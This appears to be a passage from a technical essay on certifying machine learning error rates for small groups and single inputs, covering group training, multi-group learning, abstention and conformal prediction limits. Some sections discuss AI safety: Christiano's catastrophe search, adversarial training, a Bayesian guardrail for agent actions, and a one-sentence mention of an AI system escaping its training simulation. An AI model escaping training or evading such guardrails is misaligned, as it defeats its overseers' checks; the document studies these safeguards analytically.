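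In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) prove that the gap between standard and group training can be extreme. In their example, a linear model has to separate two classes, each with a common and a rare subclass. As the rare subclasses become rarer, the accuracy of standard training on the worst subclass falls towards zero, while that of group training rises towards 100 percent. The gain can be this large because one rule works for all the subclasses, and standard training doesn't learn it. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish this imbalance from inherent hardness, which group training can't fix because the subclass looks so much like the wrong class that no model does well on it.

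Group training also requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. Sohoni and colleagues tried to do without this knowledge by training an ordinary network, clustering the images of each class by the network's internal features, and using the clusters as groups. On four image tasks, group training with the true subclass labels reduced the error rate in the worst subclass by an average of 51 percent, which would bring a rate of 40 percent down to about 20 percent. Training with the clusters reduced it by an average of 22 percent, less than half as much. Clustering with features from a large pretrained model came closer to the true-label results in some cases.

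These improvements were measured, but the training rule gives no guarantee for new cases. A large network can memorise its training data, bringing its training loss close to zero in every group, including rare ones. The worst-group training loss is then as uninformative as the average. Atbir and colleagues note that Sagawa and colleagues correct for this gap between training and new cases with a term that depends mainly on a setting the user has to tune. To guarantee anything about new members of a group, the developer still needs held-out cases or a bound.

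### Bounds on re-weighted group risks

Atbir and colleagues supply a bound of this kind. They imagine an adversary who changes the mix of groups to make the model look as bad as possible, but who can multiply each group's share by at most $1/a$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1. The risk under the worst permitted mix is

$$R^{(a)} = \max_{w} \sum_g w_g R_g, \qquad w_g \le \frac{p_g}{a}, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

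When $a = 1$, the adversary can change nothing, so $R^{(a)}$ is the average risk. As $a$ approaches zero, $R^{(a)}$ becomes the risk of the worst group. For model B, whose weak group has mass 1 percent, the worst-mix risk is 1.5 percent at $a = 0.5$, 5.5 percent at $a = 0.1$ and 50 percent at $a = 0.01$.

Their PAC-Bayesian bound limits $R^{(a)}$ for a single trained model, using the cases that trained it. In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

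$$R^{(a)} \le \hat{R}^{(a)} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2a} \sum_g p_g\, \frac{C + \ln(2K\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}^{(a)}$ is the same quantity computed on the training cases, $n_g$ is the number of those cases from group $g$, and $C$ measures how far training moved the model from a starting distribution the developer fixed without using those cases.

The formula does not solve the problem of small groups. If the sample has the same mix as the population, $n_g$ is $p_g n$, and the sum is roughly $K/n$ times the numerator. The penalty then depends on $a \times n$. To cover the case where the adversary puts all the weight on group $g$, $a$ can be no larger than $p_g$, and $p_g n$ is the number of cases from that group. With 10,000 cases, two groups with shares of 98 and 2 percent, and 95 percent confidence, the penalty is 4 percentage points at $a = 0.5$ and 20 points at $a = 0.02$, even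 if $C$ is zero. With 200 held-out cases from the small group, the square-root bound would add 9.6 points. The advantage of the PAC-Bayesian bound is that those 200 cases don't have to be held out.

Atbir and colleagues also trained networks on four imbalanced datasets to minimise the bound directly, treating each class as a group. The bounds became tighter as $a$ grew, but the value of $a$ with the tightest bound did not give the best F-score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A developer therefore has to choose $a$ by judging how much protection the small groups need, because the smallest bound can't settle the choice.

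### One predictor for overlapping groups

A fixed target such as 1 percent may be out of reach for some groups. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, propose a relative target, which researchers now call multi-group learning. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a benchmark class of simple predictors, such as all linear rules, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the list of declared groups. The learner must produce one predictor $f$ for which

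$$R_g(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_g(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

The best $h$ may differ from group to group, and $f$ has to do nearly as well on each group as that group's best $h$.

If the groups don't overlap, the learner can simply find the best rule for each group and apply it to that group's members. When groups overlap, these rules can conflict. For example, a 75-year-old diabetic might receive a treatment under the best linear rule for patients over 70 but not under the best linear rule for diabetics. Applying either rule to her may raise the other group's error rate. There may be no predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ that does well on both groups, so the learner usually has to look outside $\mathcal{H}$.

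For ordinary error rates, a predictor that gave the most probable label at every input would be the best possible for all groups at once, though it is hard to approximate with limited data. For some other losses, there may be no suitable predictor. Rothblum and Yona cite Blum and Lykouris's result for one such loss, the average of a group's false positive and false negative rates. Under this loss, the weight of one mistake depends on how many positives and negatives the group contains, so the best decision about the same patient can differ from one group to another. Rothblum and Yona show that, under a mild condition, multi-group learning is possible exactly when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and label probabilities.

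Tosh and Hsu give a simple algorithm for this problem. It starts with one predictor and looks for a group $g$ and a rule $h$ such that $h$ clearly beats the current predictor on that group's training cases. If it finds a pair, it adds the instruction "for members of $g$, use $h$" to the top of a list and searches again. A later instruction may make predictions worse for an overlapping group, in which case the algorithm returns to that group.

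Each new instruction changes predictions only inside $g$, so it lowers the average training error by the group's share of the cases times the improvement within the group. If every improvement is at least 5 percentage points and every group has at least 1 percent of the cases, the average error falls by at least 0.05 points each time. The average error starts at 100 percent at most and can't fall below zero, so the algorithm stops after at most 2,000 instructions.

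This simplicity comes with a weak guarantee. Tosh and Hsu prove three results, and the table shows how much excess error each allows over the best rule for the group, ignoring constant factors. The figures are for 1,000 benchmark rules and 20 groups, where the group in question has 1,000 training cases and the smallest group has 1 percent of the data.

| Predictor | Growth of the excess error | Value in the example |
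|---|---|---|
| List of instructions | $\big(\ln(\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert)/(0.01\, n_g)\big)^{1/3}$ | 100 points |
| More complex, randomised predictor | $\big(\ln(\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert)/n_g\big)^{1/2}$ | 10 points |
| Simple predictor, if each group has a perfect rule in $\mathcal{H}$ | $\ln(\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert)/n_g$ | 1 point |

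For the list of instructions, the size of the smallest group affects the guarantee for all the others. The randomised predictor avoids this, and its rate is nearly that of a learner that knew in advance which group mattered and trained on that group alone. It also greatly improved on Rothblum and Yona's original method, which needed a sample that grew roughly as $1/\varepsilon^8$. Halving the permitted excess error takes about 256 times as much data at that rate and 4 times as much at the square-root rate.

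### The price of covering all groups at once

The last row of the table assumes that each group has a perfect rule in $\mathcal{H}$, though different groups may need different rules. Under this assumption, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, obtain the best bounds so far. They measure the size of $\mathcal{H}$ by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. Their bound for any one group is

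$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } X \in g)\big] \le \frac{d}{n+1},$$

where the expectation is over training samples of size $n$, and $d$ counts only inputs inside $g$.

In the proof, the learner sees the labels of all but one of $n+1$ cases and must predict the hidden label. Sometimes two labellings compatible with the assumption differ only on the hidden case, and the learner has to pick one. Bergam and colleagues show that the learner can make these picks so that, whatever the true labelling, the expected number of errors inside $g$, totalled over the $n+1$ choices of hidden case, is at most $d$. The same picks work for every group on the list. Since a new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, the probability of an error inside $g$ is at most $d/(n+1)$.

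This is the probability that a random case both belongs to the group and gets a wrong prediction. The group's risk is this probability divided by the group's mass. With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.1 percent before the division. The bound on expected risk is therefore about 1 percent for a group of mass 10 percent, 10 percent for a group of mass 1 percent, and 100 percent for a group of mass 0.1 percent.

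The mass bound leads to the same division by $p_g$. If a single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ were perfect for everyone, classical theory would limit the average risk to about $d/n$, and dividing by $p_g$ would give the same limit for each group with no special algorithm. Bergam and colleagues show that these limits still hold when no single rule is right for all groups. The limits remain proportional to $1/p_g$, so they are weaker for smaller groups.

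The bound also applies to a group chosen without looking at the training sample. If an opponent sees the sample and then picks the group on which the predictor does worst, the bound needs an extra term of order $d_{\mathcal{G}} \log(n)/n$, where $d_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the VC dimension of the list of groups. Bergam and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the logarithm in general. Suppose there are 1,000 separate groups of equal size, each with its own rule to learn. It takes 1,000 random draws on average to get a member of one particular group, but about 7,500 to get a member of every group. Until then, the opponent can pick a group that the learner has never seen.

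These results are far from giving hospitals a usable certificate. The assumption of a perfect rule for each group fails wherever labels are noisy. The algorithm may also have to search through as many as $10^{33}$ labellings for a class with $d = 10$ and 10,000 inputs. Testing whatever model the hospital has on held-out cases from each group can bound the model's error on that group without assuming a perfect rule or searching through labellings.

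### Weak benchmarks, levelling down and missing groups

A relative guarantee allows a high error rate for a group if the benchmark also does badly on that group. If the best linear rule for a group is wrong 30 percent of the time, a multi-group learner with $\varepsilon$ of 2 points may be wrong 32 percent of the time and still meet its target. Rothblum and Yona point out that a developer who wanted to discriminate against a group could choose a benchmark class that contains only bad rules for it. Certification with held-out cases exposes this because it bounds the group's actual error rate. But it doesn't show whether a high rate reflects a poor model or a hard problem, and comparing the model with a benchmark helps the developer distinguish the two.

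Another objection is that attention to groups can hurt some people without helping anyone. Suppose that no model can get below 30 percent error in one hard group, while the rest of the population could have 1 percent. Requiring equal error rates would rule out the model that achieves both figures but allow one with 30 percent error for everyone. Rothblum and Yona warn that, with a rich collection of groups, equality may require useless predictions or deliberately worse ones for some groups. Group distributionally robust optimization allows either model, since both have 30 percent error in their worst group. Multi-group learning rules out the worse model if the benchmark class contains a good rule for the rest of the population, because the error there must then be close to 1 percent. The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring equality than against setting a separate limit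 for each group.

The choice of groups is harder to defend. Whoever draws up the list can leave a group out, by oversight or on purpose, and Rothblum and Yona add that deleting a feature from the data can make a group impossible to define. Declaring many more groups could reduce omissions, but it would require far more data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations. Correcting for a million tests raises the number of error-free cases needed only to 1,678 per combination, but the total is nearly 1.8 billion cases, and some combinations may have fewer than 1,678 members worldwide.

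Sohoni and colleagues use clustering to find some of the groups that nobody has named. If two subclasses of a class looked identical in a network's features, the network would have to treat them alike. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the features at least partly separate the subclasses, so clustering has a chance of finding the weaker one. The worst cluster's accuracy estimated the worst subclass's accuracy with less than half the error of overall accuracy, on average across their four tasks. However, standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subclasses with poor accuracy, so Sohoni and colleagues designed a new procedure to catch more of them. A cluster found this way can suggest a group to declare, which the developer can then certify on fresh cases.

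Even when every declared group has an error bound, smaller groups inside them can have high error rates. The mass bound applies again within each declared group, so a 1 percent error limit for patients over 70 still allows the model to be wrong about every member of a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of those patients.

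## The case for a guarantee on each input

Suppose a model's error rate is limited separately for patients over 70 and for diabetics. From these limits, a 75-year-old diabetic can learn how often the model errs on people who share one of her traits, but not whether it is right about her own scan. She also belongs to many smaller groups that nobody has specified. A per-input guarantee would limit the conditional risk $R(x)$ for her scan. Several methods can provide such a guarantee, but each must assume something about how labels depend on inputs, which the test set bound does not require.

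### What the doctor tells the patient

In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor uses a patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict how much her blood pressure will fall. If the patient hears that such predictions are 95 percent reliable, she will probably think they are that reliable for people with her record. But with marginal coverage alone, the predictions may be wrong for every patient under 25.

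The doctor could accurately explain that the 95 percent is the rate for the clinic as a whole, but a 22-year-old deciding whether to take the drug still wouldn't know how far to trust the prediction. Conditional coverage would give her a rate for people with exactly her record.

### Errors that must not happen even once

Some errors do so much harm that a good average can't make up for them. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we wouldn't let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a learner on the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, on the total reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, so the reward from safe trips can't offset a fatal crash.

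If we assign a very large loss to a catastrophe and keep averaging, the guarantees become useless. *Online Learning 3*, a forum post on learning with catastrophes, points out that standard guarantees for online learning often grow in proportion to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The target in *Low-stakes alignment* grows in the same way. If one decision can cost at most £1 billion, the target in the earlier example with a million decisions allows an average loss of £100 million per decision.

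Testing on random cases doesn't help much either. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and its owner will accept a 1 percent chance of any catastrophe in that year. The catastrophe rate can then be at most about 1 in 100 million. Certifying that rate with 95 percent confidence using the test set bound takes about 300 million cases without a catastrophe.

Christiano proposes searching for catastrophes instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. He assumes a judge who can tell from the record of any episode, real or invented, whether it is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophe, the developer adds that episode to the training data with a penalty and starts again. Once the search finds nothing more, no environment can lead the agent into a catastrophe.

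This requires that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A commenter on the post objected that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments lead to disaster whatever the agent does. Christiano's definition largely answers this objection. The judge should mark an episode only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it should have been able to handle. If a car hits a man falling from a bridge, for example, the judge would not mark the episode. This makes judging harder, because a bad decision may look harmless. For powerful systems, Christiano thinks the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

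The search would also take far too long, because an episode with 100 yes-or-no observations has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences. A practical substitute is adversarial training. A person or another model looks for inputs that make the system fail, and the developer trains the system on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a classifier that filters out text completions describing injuries, and built a tool to help the human adversaries. But even if an adversary finds no failures, there may be some it wasn't clever enough to find. Christiano himself doubts that the approach can work on its own.

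Both versions treat failures during training as harmless. *Online Learning 2*, an earlier post in the same series as *Online Learning 3*, warns that they are no longer harmless if an AI system can escape its training simulation.

### A correct model of the noise

In some settings, a textbook formula already gives conditional coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, use ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, as their example. Assume that the average response is a linear function of the input and that the noise around it follows a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. With age as the only input, the 95 percent prediction interval at age $x$ is

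$$\hat{y}(x) \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the fitted line, $s$ is the estimated spread of the noise, $\bar{x}$ is the average age in the data, and $t$ is a number from a standard table, close to 2 for large samples.

The proof uses the ratio of the prediction error at $x$ to $s$ times the square root. Under the assumptions, this ratio follows Student's $t$ distribution whatever the true line, the true spread and the ages are. The ratio therefore lies between $-t$ and $t$ with probability exactly 95 percent at every $x$. This probability is taken over the noise in both the data and the new patient's response, so an interval computed from one particular dataset may contain the new response with a probability slightly above or below 95 percent.

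Suppose the data come from 102 patients with an average age of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and $s$ is 5 mmHg. The interval extends about 10.0 mmHg on either side of the line at age 50 and 10.4 at age 20. If the assumptions hold, the interval at age 20 still has 95 percent coverage even if the data include nobody under 25, because patients in their forties and fifties determine the line for everyone.

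That is also the weakness. If the drug lowers blood pressure in 20-year-olds by 15 mmHg less than the line predicts, their coverage falls to about 19 percent. If the line is right but their responses vary twice as much as other people's, coverage falls to about 70 percent. With no young patients in the data, we couldn't detect either problem. Tibshirani and colleagues stress that exact coverage at each input is a special feature of this model. A method that must work for every distribution can't match it without returning sets too large to be useful.

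### Answering only when every candidate rule agrees

When the input determines the label, a model can avoid errors by abstaining. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only on positive cases, "no" only on negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. An algorithm whose program always outputs "I don't know" is also reliable, so they also require usefulness, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

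Their method starts from a list of candidate rules that contains the true one. It deletes every rule that contradicts a training case. The true rule contradicts none, so it always stays on the list. For a new input, the program applies each remaining rule. If they all give the same label, that label must be correct, since the true rule is among them. Otherwise, the program abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the same idea under the name perfect selective classification.

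Suppose a blood test gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. Among patients with a known diagnosis, the highest score of a healthy patient is 0.42 and the lowest score of an ill patient is 0.47. Suppose also that a patient is ill exactly when the score reaches some unknown threshold $\theta$, and that the records contain no errors. Then $\theta$ must satisfy $0.42 < \theta \le 0.47$.

| New patient's score | What the surviving thresholds imply | Model's answer |
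|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | all imply healthy | healthy |
| 0.45 | thresholds up to 0.45 imply ill, higher ones imply healthy | abstains |
| 0.60 | all imply ill | ill |

Every answer the model gives is guaranteed to be right, with no probability of failure. The known patients don't have to be a random sample. One healthy patient at 0.42 and one ill patient at 0.47 would give the same guarantee.

Random sampling matters only for how often the model abstains. Suppose the $n$ known patients and the new one are independent draws from the same population, and all $n+1$ are ranked together by score. The model abstains on the new patient only if she is the highest-scoring healthy person or the lowest-scoring ill person. She is equally likely to have any place in the ranking, so the probability that the model abstains is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 999 known patients, the model abstains on at most 0.2 percent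 of new ones on average.

### One group with a different threshold

Now suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 takes a drug that raises the score, so that for these patients illness begins at 0.60. If a healthy patient on the drug scores 0.55, the model classifies the patient as ill. All the surviving thresholds agree, and the model gives no warning.

The problem may not be visible in the data. There is a 37 percent chance that a random sample of 999 patients includes nobody on the drug. Even if the sample includes a patient on the drug, she contradicts the single-threshold rule only if her score falls in the range where the two thresholds give different answers. If the known patients include a healthy one with a score of 0.55, no single threshold fits the data, so the data at least reveal that the learner's assumption was wrong.

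This exception barely affects an average bound, since it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. A bound from held-out cases remains valid because it doesn't depend on there being a single threshold. But the per-input guarantee no longer holds for anyone with a score between 0.47 and 0.60, and someone who doesn't know about the drug's effect can't tell which of these patients have the wrong diagnosis.

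A single wrong record can do similar damage. Suppose the true threshold is 0.44 and a clerk records an ill patient with a score of 0.46 as healthy. The thresholds that fit all the records now lie between 0.46 and 0.47, so the data contain no contradiction, but the model classifies an ill patient with a score of 0.45 as healthy.

A developer who suspects the drug can record who takes it and give these patients a separate threshold. If the data include none of them, the model abstains on all of them instead of making confident errors. But someone has to think of the drug first. A separate threshold for every combination of twenty yes-or-no traits would cover many possible exceptions, but it would require far more data. Each of the million or so combinations has its own highest healthy score and lowest ill score, so the limit on abstention rises to about 2.1 million divided by $n+1$. Keeping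 that limit below 1 percent takes about 210 million known patients. In the extreme case, where any single input might be an exception, the model can answer only for inputs already in its data.

### Abstaining on low confidence

Most models that abstain instead withhold a prediction when its confidence score falls below some cut-off, as Basu's software assistant did when it passed doubtful requests to a language model. This approach, known as selective prediction, works with noisy labels and needs no list of candidate rules, but its guarantee is again an average.

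If a developer certifies that at most 1 percent of a model's answers are wrong, the certificate limits the error rate across the group of cases the model answers. As with any other group, the errors may all fall on one small subgroup.

The confidence score doesn't solve the problem of the drug. A classifier trained on patients who don't take the drug would probably be very confident that a patient with a score of 0.55 is ill, since all the training cases near that score were ill.

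### When an opponent chooses the inputs

A reliable learner's answers are correct on any input, but Rivest and Sloan's limit on how often it says "I don't know" assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training cases. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops this assumption. An opponent who knows the class of possible rules picks each input. The learner must either answer to within a set accuracy or say "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it observes the answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if the learner gives even one inaccurate answer. The probability of a failed run must stay below $\delta$, and the total number of "I don't know"s below a fixed limit.

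With a finite list of rules and no noise, the learner can again answer only when all surviving rules agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one rule, so a list of $K$ rules allows at most $K-1$ of them. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one customer is present, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, there are 380 ways to assign the two roles. An owner predicting fights this way will say "I don't know" on at most 379 evenings, although more than a million crowds are possible.

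In the blood test, the limit depends on how precisely the laboratory records the score. With three decimal places, 49 possible scores lie strictly between 0.42 and 0.47. An opponent can present patients with these scores in order from 0.421 upwards, and if all of them are healthy, the model has to abstain 49 times. If the score can take any value in the gap, the opponent can force abstentions indefinitely.

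Noise makes certainty about a single outcome impossible, so the learner has to predict a probability instead. For one coin, Li and colleagues need

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses before the learner may state the chance of heads to within $\varepsilon$. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that means saying "I don't know" 738 times about the same coin. A hospital rarely sees 738 patients with identical records, so it would have to assume that patients with similar records have similar risks.

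All of these guarantees require the true rule to be in the learner's hypothesis class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls this a major limitation of the "knows what it knows" framework, which by definition covers only learners that can represent their environment without error.

### A limit on harm in each context

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to AI systems that take actions. Because nobody can test a system on every possible pair of query and output, they suggest a guardrail that estimates the risk of each proposed action as it comes up and rejects the action if the risk is too high.

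The guardrail uses a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to the observations so far and to a given action causing harm in a given context. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory, multiplies it by the probability that the theory assigned to the observations, and rescales the results to sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the results are the theories' posterior probabilities.

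Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, but that we don't know which. Averaging the theories' estimates of the risk is unsafe, because the right theory may be outweighed by others that give lower estimates. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but it means that a single far-fetched theory can block an action. So they take the highest estimate among the theories that remain credible. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.

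| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm | Credible at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Credible at $\alpha = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| Second | 9% | 2% | yes | yes |
| Third | 1% | 60% | no | yes |
| **Limit on the risk** | | | 2% | 60% |

In this invented example, the risk averaged over the theories is 0.87 percent. A guardrail that rejects actions with a risk above 5 percent would allow this action at $\alpha = 0.05$ and reject it at $\alpha = 0.005$.

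The theorem holds for any stream of observations, including one that depends on the agent's own actions. Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's limit, at any time and in any context. The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P^*$, and so stays above $\alpha$. A theory whose posterior exceeds $\alpha$ always passes the test, because the combined probability of any set of theories is at most 1. In the example, if each theory had a prior of one third, the guarantee would hold with a probability of about 85 percent at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 98.5 percent at $\alpha = 0.005$.

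Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the largest product. Eventually the true theory has the highest posterior. From then on, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no higher. Its estimate is therefore a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

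Both results limit the conditional risk of harm in each context, as a per-input guarantee should, but they don't limit the number of harmful events over time. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent risk, has a 93 percent chance of causing harm at least once. To meet Christiano's demand over a million actions, the limit on the risk of each action would have to be tiny.

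Both results also assume that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the theorem, objects that the bound guarantees nothing without this assumption. It argues that anyone who could verify the assumption for a system working in the open world would already have shown that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is most of what the guarantee was meant to establish.

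This seems right to me in substance, though something does survive when the true theory is missing.

Bengio and colleagues note that, if the observations are independent, the posterior then concentrates on the listed theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy measures how much worse a theory predicts the observations, on average, than the truth does. A theory can therefore have the smallest relative entropy because it describes common situations well, even if it is badly wrong about the risk in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 observations.

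### When the model answers too seldom

The most practical objection to these methods is that a model may have to abstain so often that nobody would use it. In Rivest and Sloan's approach with a list of $K$ rules, the line-up argument from the blood test limits the average abstention rate to $(K-1)/(n+1)$, because each case in the line that would cause an abstention must have its own surviving rule that is wrong on that case alone. With 1,000 rules, it takes about 100,000 training cases to keep this limit below 1 percent. A learner that may make errors needs only about 990 cases to find a rule with an average error of at most 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because the number of cases it needs grows with the logarithm of $K$.

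The gap can be wider when an opponent chooses the inputs. Suppose a treatment works only for patients who have every trait in some unknown subset of $n$ traits. Li and colleagues note that a learner that is allowed to make errors can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most $n+1$ times. A learner that must never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows as $2^{n/2}$. For 40 traits, that is at most 41 errors against about a million abstentions. If an error means a wasted prescription, most hospitals would prefer the 41 errors.

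Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten actions, up to 25 times per episode, and learns about their rewards as it goes. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the agent "explodes" and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The theories correspond to 1,024 equally probable settings of the rewards. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to zero rejected almost all actions, which led to few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to simple averaging over the theories.

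The guarantee applies only at small values of $\alpha$, where the guardrail is most cautious. With a prior of 1/1,024 for the true theory, 95 percent confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. In practice, at larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's limit was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem requires. But this frequency is misleading because it is an average over all actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk. The average was high because of less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

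Abstention also helps only if something safe happens next. A hospital can pass the case to a doctor, but a car in moving traffic has to keep steering. Abstentions may also be concentrated in one group, because Rivest and Sloan's limit on them is an average over the input distribution. In the screening programme with 100,000 decisions a year, an abstention rate of 1 percent sends 1,000 cases to doctors, and those could be the 1,000 people in the rare group. They would avoid model B's 50 percent error rate but would all have to wait for a doctor, while everyone else got an immediate result.

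## What data alone can certify below the average

The per-input guarantees in the previous section all depended on assumptions about how labels relate to inputs. Several theorems show that without such assumptions, a developer who has only random cases can guarantee almost nothing about small groups or single inputs beyond the mass bound.

### A region that the test cases miss

A hospital tests a diagnostic model on 5,000 random patients. It also wants to know how the model does in a region of inputs with mass 1 in 10,000, say patients with one unusual combination of age, weight and blood count. The probability that no test patient falls in the region is

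$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

Suppose a second population is identical except in this region, where the correct diagnosis is never the one the model gives. A sample with no cases from the region is equally probable under both populations, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

This limits every possible procedure. Suppose a procedure sometimes certifies that the model's error rate in the region is below 100 percent, and that it issues a false certificate in at most 5 percent of samples, whatever the population. In the altered population every such certificate is false, so the samples that miss the region and still lead to a certificate have a total probability of at most 5 percent. The same limit therefore holds in the original population. Even if the model is perfect in the original population, the procedure issues a certificate with a probability of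 at most 44 percent, which is this 5 percent plus the 39 percent chance that the sample hits the region.

With about 30,000 test patients, the chance of a miss falls to 5 percent, and a region a tenth as large needs ten times as many patients. If the region shrinks to a single input with probability zero, such as one exact set of unrounded laboratory values, a random sample never contains it. The procedure can then issue a certificate at most 5 percent of the time, however good the model is. Ignoring the data and issuing certificates at random, one time in 20, would do just as well.

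This argument is about the error rate of a fixed model. Prediction sets seem to avoid this problem, because a method can return a larger set when there is little information about an input, but this leaves open how much larger the set has to be.

### Prediction sets at a single input

Vovk proved a limit on conditional coverage in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman proved a similar result in 2014. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, if a method for predicting a number has conditional coverage under every distribution, then its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom. An atom is an input with positive probability, such as a blood group when blood group is the only input, but not an exact, unrounded weight.

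The proof uses altered populations again. Take an input $x_0$ that is not an atom and any response $y$, however absurd, say a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg. In the altered population, every patient with record $x_0$ has response $y$, and nothing else changes. The $n$ cases from which the method learns have the same distribution in both populations, since none of them has record $x_0$. So the method returns the same sets at $x_0$ with the same probabilities. Conditional coverage in the altered population requires the set to contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and therefore

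$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x_0)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } y$$

in the original population too. On any stretch of responses of length $K$, the set then covers at least $(1-\alpha)K$ on average. Since $K$ can be as large as we like, the expected length is infinite.

Conditional coverage is allowed to fail on a set of inputs with probability zero, such as a single input. The proof can therefore alter the labels in a small region rather than at a single input, with the region so small that almost certainly none of the $n$ cases fall in it.

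Tibshirani and colleagues derive the same theorem from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. They turn a prediction method into a test that rejects whenever the new label falls outside the prediction set. The null hypothesis is that the new label comes from the population's label distribution at the input $x_0$. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is then a miss, so conditional coverage limits its probability to $\alpha$. Under the alternative, the label at $x_0$ is drawn uniformly from all possible labels. The test's power, its probability of rejecting when the alternative is true, equals the average share of possible labels outside the set.

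A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam bounds this power above by $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the null hypothesis and the alternative. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is zero here because the null hypothesis allows a population whose labels at $x_0$ are uniform and which differs from the original only at $x_0$, an input that no sample contains. So the power is at most $\alpha$, and the set must contain at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all labels on average.

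In this form the result also covers tasks with a finite list of labels. With ten possible diagnoses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method must return nine on average at every input that isn't an atom. It could do this without using the patient's data, by listing all ten diagnoses 90 percent of the time and none otherwise.

### Every group above a minimum size

A hospital might ask for a weaker guarantee, with coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group of mass at least $p$ and no protection for smaller groups. One way to get this is to use a method that misses the true answer with overall probability at most $\alpha p$. By the mass bound, its miss probability in a group of mass $p_g \ge p$ is then at most $\alpha p / p_g \le \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$, this gives the overall coverage of 99.5 percent from the doctor example.

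The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that, when the inputs have no atoms, essentially no method needs less.

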